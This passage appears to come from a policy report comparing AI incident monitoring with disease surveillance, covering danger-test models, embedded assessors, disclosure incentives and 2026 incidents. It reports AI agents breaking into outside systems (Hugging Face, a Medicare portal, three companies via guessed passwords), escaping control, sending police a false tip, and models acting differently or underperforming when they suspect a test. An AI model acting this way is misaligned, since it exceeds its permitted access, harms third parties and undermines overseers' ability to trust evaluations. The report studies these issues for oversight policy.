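Now suppose nobody has had the money or time to build good tests for dangers above level 6, so the rate there falls to 0.1. With the weaker tests, the system passes through one level at a rate of 0.5 and four levels at a rate of 0.1:

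exp(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)) = exp(−0.9) ≈ 0.41

| Tests up to level 6 | Tests above level 6 | Chance of missing the crossing | Average delay if noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (2) | Strong (2) | Almost 0% | 0.5 periods |
| Weak (0.5) | Weak (0.5) | 8% | 1.5 periods |
| Strong (2) | Very weak (0.1) | 9% | Just under 0.5 periods |
| Weak (0.5) | Very weak (0.1) | 41% | 1.27 periods |

In the last row, the average delay is shorter than with consistently weak tests, even though testing has become worse. The average includes only crossings that somebody noticed, so it omits the worst failures, just as studies of the 7-1-7 target do.

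The other kind of error is bias, which Bova and colleagues define as the gap between the estimated and the true danger. Their formula implies that when the true level reaches 10, the average estimate is about 8.0 with consistently weak tests, and only about 5.4 if testing becomes sparser above level 6. Officials would then think the system had barely crossed the threshold when it was far beyond it.

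Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the testing budget between tests just above the current estimate and tests of more severe dangers. If every test were near the threshold, officials would not see the danger approaching and might cut funding for tests because nothing seemed to be happening. Bova and colleagues also warn that competition can make developers invest less in testing as models improve. The early tests then stay accurate for a while, but their error grows suddenly once models outgrow them, so a good record may be falsely reassuring.

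These numbers are illustrative and are not fitted to any real evaluation. The paper acknowledges that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Hacking and biology abilities do not lie on one scale, and real tests produce false alarms, which matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to act. The main lesson is that good tests of current abilities reveal little about how soon anyone will notice future ones, and it does not depend on the exact figures.

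### Where a test result should go

A warning also has to reach people who can use it. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September. The public first saw them 47 days later, on 9 November, in a summary that Anthropic had been able to review and edit.

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues proposed a faster route in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024). A dual-use capability is one with both beneficial and harmful uses, such as finding flaws in software. Anyone who found evidence of such a capability, whether a developer, an outside tester or an independent researcher, would send it to a coordinator in the US government. Some reports would be compulsory and others voluntary. The coordinator would sort them and pass the important ones to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to investigate or reduce the danger.

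Suppose a developer finds during training that its model can break into a type of hospital software. Under this proposal, the developer would tell the coordinator, which would alert the software's maker and the health agencies before the model's release. The state laws on AI incidents would normally not require a report, because nobody has been hurt. The proposal would also close the gap that Wasil and colleagues noticed in President Biden's executive order, because it would cover abilities discovered outside formal tests.

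O'Brien and colleagues borrowed the idea from cybersecurity, where researchers tell a company privately about a flaw so it can fix the flaw before attackers learn of it. A capability is harder to deal with than a flaw, which one update can repair. A model that is good at finding flaws may threaten thousands of programs, whose makers need different amounts of time to fix them. The coordinator would also hold a list of the most dangerous things AI can do, which would be valuable to a spy or a criminal, so it would have to decide how much detail each defender needs.

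### When the model suspects a test

Unlike a flu virus in a laboratory ferret, an AI model can behave differently because it is being watched. METR states that models are typically aware of being tested and behave better when they are.

According to December 2026 figures in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of how a model chooses to behave. AISI also found that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

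A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic tried to measure how often Mythos 5.2 acted on it by examining the model's internal workings during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. A model that suspects a test might become more careful, or it might take risks because it thinks nothing is real.

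Better behavior on a test is hard to interpret if the model may have known it was being tested. In an AISI test, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models behaved better when researchers replayed the scenario. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

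Tests of ability are more reliable, at least when the model succeeds. A model that takes over Zero Energy has shown that it can, whatever it believed about the network. For now, failure is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, because a model that suspects a test could deliberately underperform. METR is improving its automated monitors to catch this.

Doctors are used to doubting negative results and kept testing the Washington flu patient after three negative swabs. Repeating a test on an AI model helps less if the model recognises every version as a test, since all the results would be wrong for the same reason. Better evidence could come from records of how a model behaves in ordinary use, where there are fewer signs of a test. METR is considering how companies could track and investigate cases that arise in ordinary use.

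### Acting before anyone is hurt

A capability leads to harm only if someone uses it or the model acts on its own, and safeguards and defences fail. Nobody has good estimates of how likely these events are. The equivalent estimates for flu are also imprecise, but scientists can compare a new virus with the viruses that caused four pandemics since 1918.

Acting on a danger that never arrives can do harm. In 1976, after a new swine flu killed a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey, the US government set out to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people had the vaccine before officials stopped the programme in December. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. An AI developer that withholds a model because of a mistaken test result would also do some harm, for instance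 by denying security staff a tool for finding flaws.

Acting early matters because some steps cannot be undone. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Wasil and colleagues add that scientists may not fully agree about a danger until an emergency is very close. They therefore want governments to choose in advance which findings would trigger an emergency plan, and to rehearse the response. Choosing in advance also makes it harder for a company to explain away an unwelcome result when a release date is near.

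Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the 1976 swine flu programme for the government, criticised officials for deciding to use the vaccine at the same time as they decided to make it. Officials could have stockpiled doses and waited to see whether the virus spread. A similar two-step approach would suit AI. A worrying test result could be enough to restrict access to the model and start repairing vulnerable software, while more disruptive measures, such as halting the model's use, could wait for a second test of a different kind or evidence of misuse. This works only if the further evidence would arrive in time. If a model's weights were about to become public, officials would have to decide based on the first test alone.

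## How can outsiders monitor models that companies keep private?

Three hospitals, a university laboratory and a state laboratory handled the Washington flu patient or the patient's samples, and any of them could have raised the alarm. An unreleased AI model, by contrast, sits on one company's computers, along with the logs of what it has done. If the model misbehaves entirely inside that company, only the company that created the hazard can detect it. Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's models in July only because they had broken into its systems.

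Health authorities have faced this problem in two forms. One government did not share its virus samples, and laboratories across the United States keep dangerous pathogens behind locked doors.

### Indonesia's virus samples

In early 2007 Indonesia, which had recorded more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, stopped sending virus samples to WHO's flu laboratories. It had supplied them for free, then learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Rich countries were likely to buy most of the doses. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, argued that Indonesia had rights over viruses found on its territory and should share in any benefits from them.

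The International Health Regulations require states to report information about an outbreak but do not clearly require them to share virus samples. Without samples, foreign laboratories could not check whether the Indonesian virus was adapting to people or whether planned vaccines still matched it.

WHO's member states took until May 2011 to settle the dispute, with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. It covers flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, and works as a bargain:

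- Countries promptly send samples to WHO's network of laboratories.
- A vaccine maker that wants those samples signs a standard contract with WHO. It chooses from a list of benefits to provide, such as donating about a tenth of its vaccine output in a pandemic or selling a similar share at an affordable price.
- Companies that use the network also pay towards it every year. Together they cover half of its running costs, which came to about $28 million a year at the start. Much of the money helps poorer countries prepare for a pandemic.

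The money has arrived, and most of the large flu vaccine makers have signed contracts. The most important promise is untested because there has been no flu pandemic since 2009. In an emergency, a government might block vaccine exports whatever the manufacturer has signed. The Framework does not legally bind the countries that are supposed to share samples. Companies can also now make some vaccines from a published genetic sequence, so a company that never needs the sample may never have to sign the contract.

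This bargain would be hard to copy for AI. WHO had something to offer Indonesia, which was a victim of the virus and wanted vaccines, but an AI company built the model itself and already profits from it. The standard contract is more useful because it settles what each side gets before an emergency. AI companies still negotiate access with each outside assessor separately.

### Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens

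Like an AI company, a laboratory working with anthrax or Ebola virus may have an accident that only its own staff witness. The Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC and the US Department of Agriculture jointly run, therefore regulates laboratories before anything goes wrong. A laboratory must register, list the pathogens and toxins it will hold, describe the work and name everyone who will have access. The FBI checks those people's records. Inspectors visit before work can start, and the laboratory needs permission to transfer a pathogen to anyone else.

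Once registered, the laboratory must immediately report three kinds of event:

- a theft, when someone takes a pathogen or toxin without authorisation
- a loss, when the laboratory cannot account for it
- a release, when a worker is exposed or the material gets past the primary containment

None of these requires anyone to fall ill. The newest annual report listed in CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* covers 2024. The table shows its figures alongside those from the Federal Select Agent Program's report for 2023.

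| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of theft | 0 | 0 |
| Reports of loss | 8 | 9 |
| Reports of release | 215 | 273 |
| Releases that made a worker ill | 1 | 0 |
| People approved for access | 8,599 | 8,902 |
| Inspections | 197 | 196 |

Reports of release rose by 27%, from 25 to about 31 for every 1,000 people with access. We cannot tell from these figures alone whether accidents became more common or laboratories became more willing to report them. But the regulator receives reports of hundreds of near misses a year from only 230 registered organisations and knows how many people could have had an accident, while no AI regulator has either number.

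Hospital and diagnostic laboratories, registered or not, must also notify the programme when they identify a listed pathogen or toxin, and it received 1,484 of these notices in 2024. Members of the public can report safety problems confidentially to two government inspectors general, but only one report came in that way in 2024.

A laboratory can still break reporting rules, as Texas A&M University did when it failed to report that a worker had caught brucellosis, a bacterial infection, in one of its laboratories in 2006. The Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group, uncovered the case the following year through public-records requests. The CDC then suspended the university's work with listed pathogens, and the university paid a $1 million penalty. Public-records laws do not cover a private AI company's internal records, so a watchdog could not have used the same method on OpenAI.

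### The inquiry at OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face breach and decided what they could see. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) reports that three researchers had six days to examine well over a thousand long transcripts and more than a million message-board entries. They could not read everything, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the material, although Sol was one of the two models involved in the breach.

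The investigators received much more complete data only near the end of their inquiry. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood wrote that their understanding then "shifted greatly", which suggests that an inquiry a few days shorter might have reached different conclusions. The investigators never had access to the unreleased prototype that ran 95% of the agents. WHO had a similar problem with Indonesia in 2007, when it could learn about patients but could not study the virus.

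Forlini reports that the period the investigators could examine began on 7 July, but Jackson and Ford say it began on 26 June. If Jackson and Ford are right, the investigators could at least look at the 27 June decision to let the evaluation continue.

OpenAI did not have to invite anyone, and Jackson and Ford accept that the amount of data and the short time may have justified some of the limits. They object that the company under investigation chose the investigators and the evidence. METR had published a proposal in July for what outside investigators should ask and what access they might need, but no regulator had the job of turning it into a rule.

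### Assessors inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Pre-release tests also reveal little about the company's own precautions, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model.

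METR took a broader approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Companies let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information could appear in the public version. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company is about to release a model. It is the AI industry's closest equivalent to a routine inspection, but companies can decline to take part.

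In October Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it shows the evidence to outsiders, who publish their conclusions (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Under older terms, it could have blocked publication of an earlier METR assessment, though it did not remove anything (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

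OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Apollo Research will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than independent assessment.

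The table compares three of the arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| What the company can redact | Any non-public information in METR's November assessment | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
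| What the assessor can say about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affected its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of one company's terms for outside monitoring. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for more access. Transluce takes no payment. It will examine at least one model that only OpenAI's employees can use, but it cannot publish results about such models, so the public would not learn of any danger it found in them. The full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, where Transluce can also take disputes, but no government agency is listed as a recipient.

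The rules about talking to staff are also strict. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that assessors would have "employee-like access", but none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, its assessors must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Apollo Research, quoted by Mowshowitz, says its assessors can publish what they learn from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. An assessor would therefore struggle to pass on the kind of inside tip that Wasil and colleagues wanted governments to collect through interviews and hotlines.

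OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the deal. That right has some value because it lets readers discount conclusions whose evidence is missing. Publication may also be slow, because the principles for outside assessors that OpenAI published in September allow time to fix problems before a finding becomes public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

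The first results from Anthropic show both the value of this access and how little of the evidence reaches the public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Nobody without private data could have made that judgement with much confidence, and METR was free to publish it.

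The judgement appeared on 5 November, almost four months after the date it concerned. On the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep confidential information from helping rival developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers have to trust METR's reading of it. Health departments also withhold patients' names and some details of an outbreak, but they hold the full record and do not need a hospital's permission to act on it.

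### Models that anyone can run

An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, creates the reverse problem. Any researcher can test it without asking for permission, but its developer cannot see what people do with it. Suppose a small firm uses a downloaded model to run an agent that handles customers' accounts, and the agent deletes some of the records. The developer receives no logs, and the website that distributed the model has a record only of the download. Only the firm and its customers know about the damage, and they may not realise that the model was at fault.

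*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) summarises a memo the pair wrote about New York's RAISE Act for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University. The Act identifies frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them. Matias and Zhang argue that this misses much of the danger from agents, which depends more on how independently an agent acts, which tools it can use and where people deploy it. By early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools. Half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments, and most of those could, for example, browse the web or control a computer.

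In a more alarming example from June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm. The worm changed its strategy as it spread between devices. If criminals released something similar, there might be no company to report it, no central log and no way to switch the model off.

Matias and Zhang want incident reporting to cover everyone in the supply chain, from those who train a model to those who deploy it. They also want cheaper ways to report, common standards for describing incidents and strong rules on conflicts of interest. This is close to ordinary disease surveillance. Cases could turn up anywhere, so reports would have to come from the people who see the damage, such as business customers, security firms and hosting companies. The system would also have the usual weaknesses of disease surveillance.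 Many of these people would not recognise a case, and nobody could calculate a rate from downloads, since one copy might sit unused while another ran a million tasks.

| | Unreleased model | Model on the company's servers | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can test it | The company and those it invites | Any customer, within limits | Anyone |
| Who can see how people use it | The company | The company | Each user or business, for its own copy |
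| Who might notice harm | The company, unless the model reaches outsiders | The company, users and victims | Users and victims |

### What a laboratory rule for AI would require

The rules for pathogen laboratories are a better precedent for monitoring unreleased models than the flu-sample bargain. Like a laboratory, an AI developer chose to hold the hazard, knows more about it than anyone else and may be the only one to see an accident. The laboratory rules also let the regulator act when cooperation fails, whereas the flu Framework gives WHO no such power over a country that keeps its samples.

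The duty to report would need definitions of theft, loss and release that do not depend on harm. Theft could mean copying a model's weights without permission. Loss could mean that the company cannot account for a copy of a model or for an agent it has started. Release could mean that a model has reached systems outside its intended test environment, even if it did nothing there. This definition of release would have covered the unauthorised internet access that a team at OpenAI noticed in late May.

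A government would also need a register of the most capable models, including those that a company has no plans to release. Only a handful of companies train such models, far fewer than the 230 organisations registered to hold dangerous pathogens. But models are harder to list by name than pathogens such as anthrax, because a company may save many versions of a model during one training run, and nobody can tell from a version's name whether it is dangerous. It would be more practical to register each large training run than each version, and to require an update when tests reveal an important new ability. The Federal Select Agent Program already handles changes in a similar way, and approved 960 amendments to laboratories' registrations in 2024 after review.

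Inspectors would need the right to choose what they examine and whom they interview. They would also need to visit more often than the inspectors of pathogen laboratories, who made fewer than one visit per registered organisation in 2024. In 2025 those inspectors took an average of 19 working days to issue a final report, according to the Federal Select Agent Program, and an AI company could train or release a new model in that time. Assessors who work inside the company every day are better suited to AI, so the arrangement at Anthropic is worth keeping, but the government rather than the company should set its terms.

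A regulator could protect trade secrets by holding the full evidence in confidence and publishing only a summary and the number of thefts, losses and releases. But the inspectors would also become a target for spies and hackers. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but an inspectorate with access to several companies' unreleased models would be a much more valuable target.

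The regulator would also need the power to suspend work, which the CDC used at Texas A&M. The EU's AI Office can already demand information and test models, though lawyers disagree about how far its authority extends to unreleased models. A suspension would be useful only if it came before the company published the model's weights.

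## Why do governments and companies hide bad news, and what makes them report it?

A rule requiring AI companies to report thefts, losses and releases works only if the companies admit to them. Governments also have to choose whether to report a disease outbreak, and several that reported promptly lost a great deal of money.

*Impediments to Global Surveillance of Infectious Diseases* (Cash and Narasimhan, 2000) uses outbreaks in Peru and India to argue that poor countries gain little from reporting disease and suffer large economic losses when they do. In early 1991, Peru reported South America's first cholera epidemic in about a century. Other countries restricted imports of Peruvian fish and other food, and tourists stayed away. A widely cited estimate puts the loss at $770 million, roughly a fifth of Peru's annual export earnings. In September 1994, India reported pneumonic plague in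 Surat, where about 50 people died. WHO advised against restricting travel and trade, but several countries stopped flights anyway. Estimates of the cost to India start at about $1.7 billion.

South Africa's experience with Omicron was similar. On 24 November 2021 the country told WHO about a new variant of the COVID-19 virus. The next day Britain announced that it would suspend flights from six southern African countries, and the European Union and the United States soon followed. A tourism industry survey put cancelled bookings in the first two days at close to a billion rand, or about $60 million. Dutch scientists later found Omicron in samples from 19 and 23 November, so the variant had reached Europe before South Africa reported it.

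China was slow to report SARS to the World Health Organization (WHO). According to *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007), officials in Guangdong told the national health ministry about a cluster of unusual pneumonia in November 2002, but WHO received no official report until February 2003. Later that month, an infected doctor from Guangdong spent one night in a Hong Kong hotel and infected at least 16 other people. By May there were 7,000 cases in 30 countries.

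Chinese officials kept hiding cases after admitting the outbreak. In early April 2003 the health minister said that Beijing had 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, then told journalists that one hospital in the city had 60. On 20 April the government raised Beijing's total from 37 to 339 and dismissed the minister and the city's mayor.

SARS cost the world an estimated tens of billions of dollars. Nobody knows how much of that an honest report in November would have saved, since laboratories had not yet found the virus. But much of the damage fell on places such as Hong Kong, Singapore and Toronto, and a government has little reason to consider losses elsewhere when deciding whether to stay silent.

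### A simple model of the decision

Suppose a government knows about an outbreak that nobody else has noticed. Let C be the cost of exposure, such as lost trade, and H the value of the help the government gets if it reports the outbreak. Let q be the chance that the news comes out even if the government hides it, and P the extra penalty for having hidden it.

If the government reports, it gains H and loses C. If it conceals the outbreak, it loses nothing when the secret holds, but loses C + P when the secret comes out. The expected loss from concealment is therefore q(C + P), and reporting is the better choice when:

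H − C > −q(C + P)

which rearranges to:

H + qP > (1 − q)C

Solving for q gives the chance of discovery above which reporting pays:

q > (C − H) ÷ (C + P)

With C = 100, H = 10 and P = 20, that is 90 ÷ 120, or 0.75. A government should report if it thinks it has a 20% chance of keeping the secret, but not if it thinks the chance is 50%. The table changes one value at a time.

| Change | C | H | P | Reporting pays if q exceeds |
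|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 100 | 10 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Exposure costs half as much | 50 | 10 | 20 | 0.57 |
| Twice as much help | 100 | 20 | 20 | 0.67 |
| Twice the penalty | 100 | 10 | 40 | 0.64 |
| No penalty | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| No penalty and no help | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

In the last row, a government that cares only about these costs never gains by reporting, however likely discovery is.

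Penalties are a weak incentive to report when discovery is unlikely. If the chance of discovery, q, is 0.5, a penalty above 80 makes reporting worthwhile. The penalty must exceed 260 if q is 0.25, and 800 if q is 0.1, which is eight times the loss from exposure. No international body could impose a penalty close to that size on a state, and the International Health Regulations have no fines.

In the model, a government either reports an outbreak or hides it, but most concealment is delay. An official can stay silent this week and report next week if journalists start asking questions. The model also leaves out the harm the outbreak does at home as it grows, which gives an honest government a further reason to report. The person who decides may also face quite different consequences from the country as a whole. A provincial official can lose a job over an outbreak that the national government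 would have wanted to hear about.

### What the silent country looks like from outside

Malani and Laxminarayan (2011), in *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, model this decision as a signalling game. The government has private but imperfect evidence of an outbreak and decides whether to disclose it. Its trading partners try to infer what it knows from that choice, then decide whether to impose sanctions.

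One of their results is that not all sanctions discourage reporting. Trading partners may suspect that a silent country is hiding something, or has failed to notice it, and restrict trade just in case. A country that will suffer anyway has less to lose by being honest. Suppose suspicion alone costs a silent country 40 in the simple model, while open exposure still costs 100. Reporting then adds only 60 to its losses, and the threshold falls from 0.75 to:

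(100 − 40 − 10) ÷ (100 − 40 + 20) = 50 ÷ 80 ≈ 0.63

Malani and Laxminarayan also find that better diagnostic tests may not lead to more disclosure. Trading partners can dismiss a report based on vague symptoms, but a report backed by a reliable test is likely to bring heavy sanctions, so governments have more to lose by disclosing the result. They are more optimistic about informal surveillance, which can reveal an outbreak without the government's consent. This is the main economic argument for outside checks such as ProMED.

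Incentives to report also affect detection. Resources' *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks* explains that a country has to detect an outbreak before it can report it, so a country that expects to gain from reporting has more reason to spend money on detection. The same article applies the model to hospitals deciding whether to report medical errors. An AI company makes a similar decision about detection when it chooses how many of its old transcripts to search.

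### Do real governments behave this way?

The best test comes from meningitis in Africa. Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, collected 54 African countries' reports to WHO between 1966 and 2002. Two developments during that time changed countries' incentives to report. Vaccination requirements for Hajj pilgrims began in 1988, which made a reputation for meningitis more damaging. By 1996 an international arrangement was supplying vaccine to countries with outbreaks, which made reporting more useful.

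Reporting changed as the model predicts. After 1988, fewer countries reported meningitis, and the drop was clearest among those that had reported relatively few cases in the 1960s and 1970s. After 1996, countries that had reported no outbreaks before began to do so. Laxminarayan and colleagues conclude that in the long run such incentives probably matter more for prompt reporting than help with surveillance does. The second result is harder to interpret than the first, because Africa had its largest recorded meningitis epidemic up to that time in 1996, and some countries may have had more to report.

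In *Concealing Disease* (2019), the political scientist Catherine Worsnop studied why governments report outbreaks late. She used data on outbreaks between 1996 and 2014 to compare two explanations: governments cannot detect outbreaks, or they do not want to report them. She found that unwillingness contributes to delay, because governments fear barriers to trade and travel. Building laboratories may therefore not be enough. Nobody can observe what a government knew and when, so Worsnop had to infer motive from the pattern of delays. But her finding is consistent with the meningitis data, which are a quite different kind of evidence.

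### What candour costs an AI company

An AI company whose failures become public risks lawsuits, lost customers, attention from regulators and an advantage for its rivals. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that a good incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is the same information a plaintiff or prosecutor would want.

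The legal danger has been modest so far. Fischer and Presta note that the main US computer-crime law applies only if someone intentionally accessed a system without authorisation, which is hard to prove when a model acted by itself. Most of the known attacks also exposed no personal data. The commercial danger could be much larger for a company about to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was when it filed for an offering in October.

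Suppose a company expects a valuation of $1 trillion, and fears that disclosing an incident would reduce it by a tenth of a percent. Its cost of exposure is $1 billion. California's SB 53 allows a penalty of at most $1 million per violation. If reporting brings the company no benefit, it pays only when the chance of discovery exceeds:

1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 1) ≈ 99.9%

Europe's maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion. A fine that large would lower the threshold to 40%, but a company wouldn't take for granted that the law covers the incident or that the regulator would impose the full amount.

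A share offering also gives a company a reason to be honest. Investors can sue if it leaves a serious problem out of its offering documents, so hiding one carries a larger penalty than it did when the company was private.

### The disclosures of 2026

Several incidents besides the Hugging Face breach became public between September and October 2026. The table shows who learned of each one and when.

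| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told those affected | When the public learned | Did an outsider force it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September | No |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | Late July | Date not published | 18 September | Yes, a newspaper |
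| OpenAI agents fill a German wiki | Not published | Weeks before the public, according to Reuters | Not published | 4 September | Yes, researchers |
| OpenAI agents use RubyGems | May | Not published | Not published | 11 September | Yes, researchers |
| OpenAI's six cases of misbehaviour | From October 2025 | Not published | Mostly internal | 16 September | No |
| Anthropic model files visa forms | May and August | Not published | By October | October | No |
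| Anthropic model sends police a false tip | July | Late September | Early October | October | No |

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline of the Medicare case, which documents tabled in Australia's parliament record almost to the minute. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get private data from one government institute, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

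OpenAI took 54 days to record the incident, which it found while reviewing billions of old agent runs, and another 29 days to tell Services Australia. It sent an email at 2.42 am Australian time to an inbox for public reports of security flaws. Researchers who find a hole in a government website normally use such an inbox, and the email read like one of their reports. It said that a model had "identified a way to make the server carry out instructions". But OpenAI was the intruder, and a message to a senior official would have been more appropriate.

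The Australian government was slow as well. Staff at Services Australia did not notice the email for almost 36 hours and did not confirm the flaw until 15 September. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute. Messages from that period show officials worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, complained publicly that OpenAI had taken too long (Fortune, *'Expressed my disappointment'*, 2026). The company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to Fischer and Presta, it explained that it had waited to complete its own investigation when it should have shared preliminary findings. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October about new measures to prevent a repeat. Sam Altman, the chief executive,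 did not attend (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

OpenAI's explanation is plausible. Officials in the H5N5 flu case also waited for a second laboratory before they notified WHO, but they waited only two days. Disclosure also brought OpenAI a parliamentary inquiry and a public rebuke from a head of government, even though it had found the incident itself and told the victim voluntarily. Other companies may conclude that they should report sooner, or that they should not search billions of old runs.

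#### Four companies and one testing firm

The Gemini breaches come closer to an experiment, because four companies received much the same bad news at about the same time. The firm Irregular ran hacking tests for Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and the models had internet access they were not supposed to have. In one of Google's tests, a fictional target had the same name as a real company. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini guessed passwords until it got into the real one. In two other cases, Gemini found login details in a public repository and used them. Google says the model stopped each time it identified the company as real.

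Irregular notified all four developers in late July. They went public separately over the next seven weeks, and Google was last, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). Google confirmed the breaches on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. It had told the affected companies but thought the incidents did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google also said the model had done no damage, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests*.

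Google was unlikely to keep the secret, because Irregular and the three victims knew, and by August the press had linked Irregular to the other developers' breaches. The simple model still explains why Google waited until someone asked. It expected no help and saw no penalty for silence. The other three developers faced similar incentives but spoke earlier, so the model is incomplete. They may have valued a reputation for openness, or expected worse coverage if a journalist broke the story first.

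The delay also hid the common cause. As the announcements came out one by one, the public saw models escaping control at several companies. Constantin argues that the problem was largely a faulty test environment from one supplier, Irregular. An epidemiologist who received all four reports in July could have traced them to that supplier within days.

#### What outside researchers found

Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a long-dormant German wiki for software developers, and published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known for weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure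 framework within weeks* quotes OpenAI as saying it was "past time" to define standards for such disclosures.

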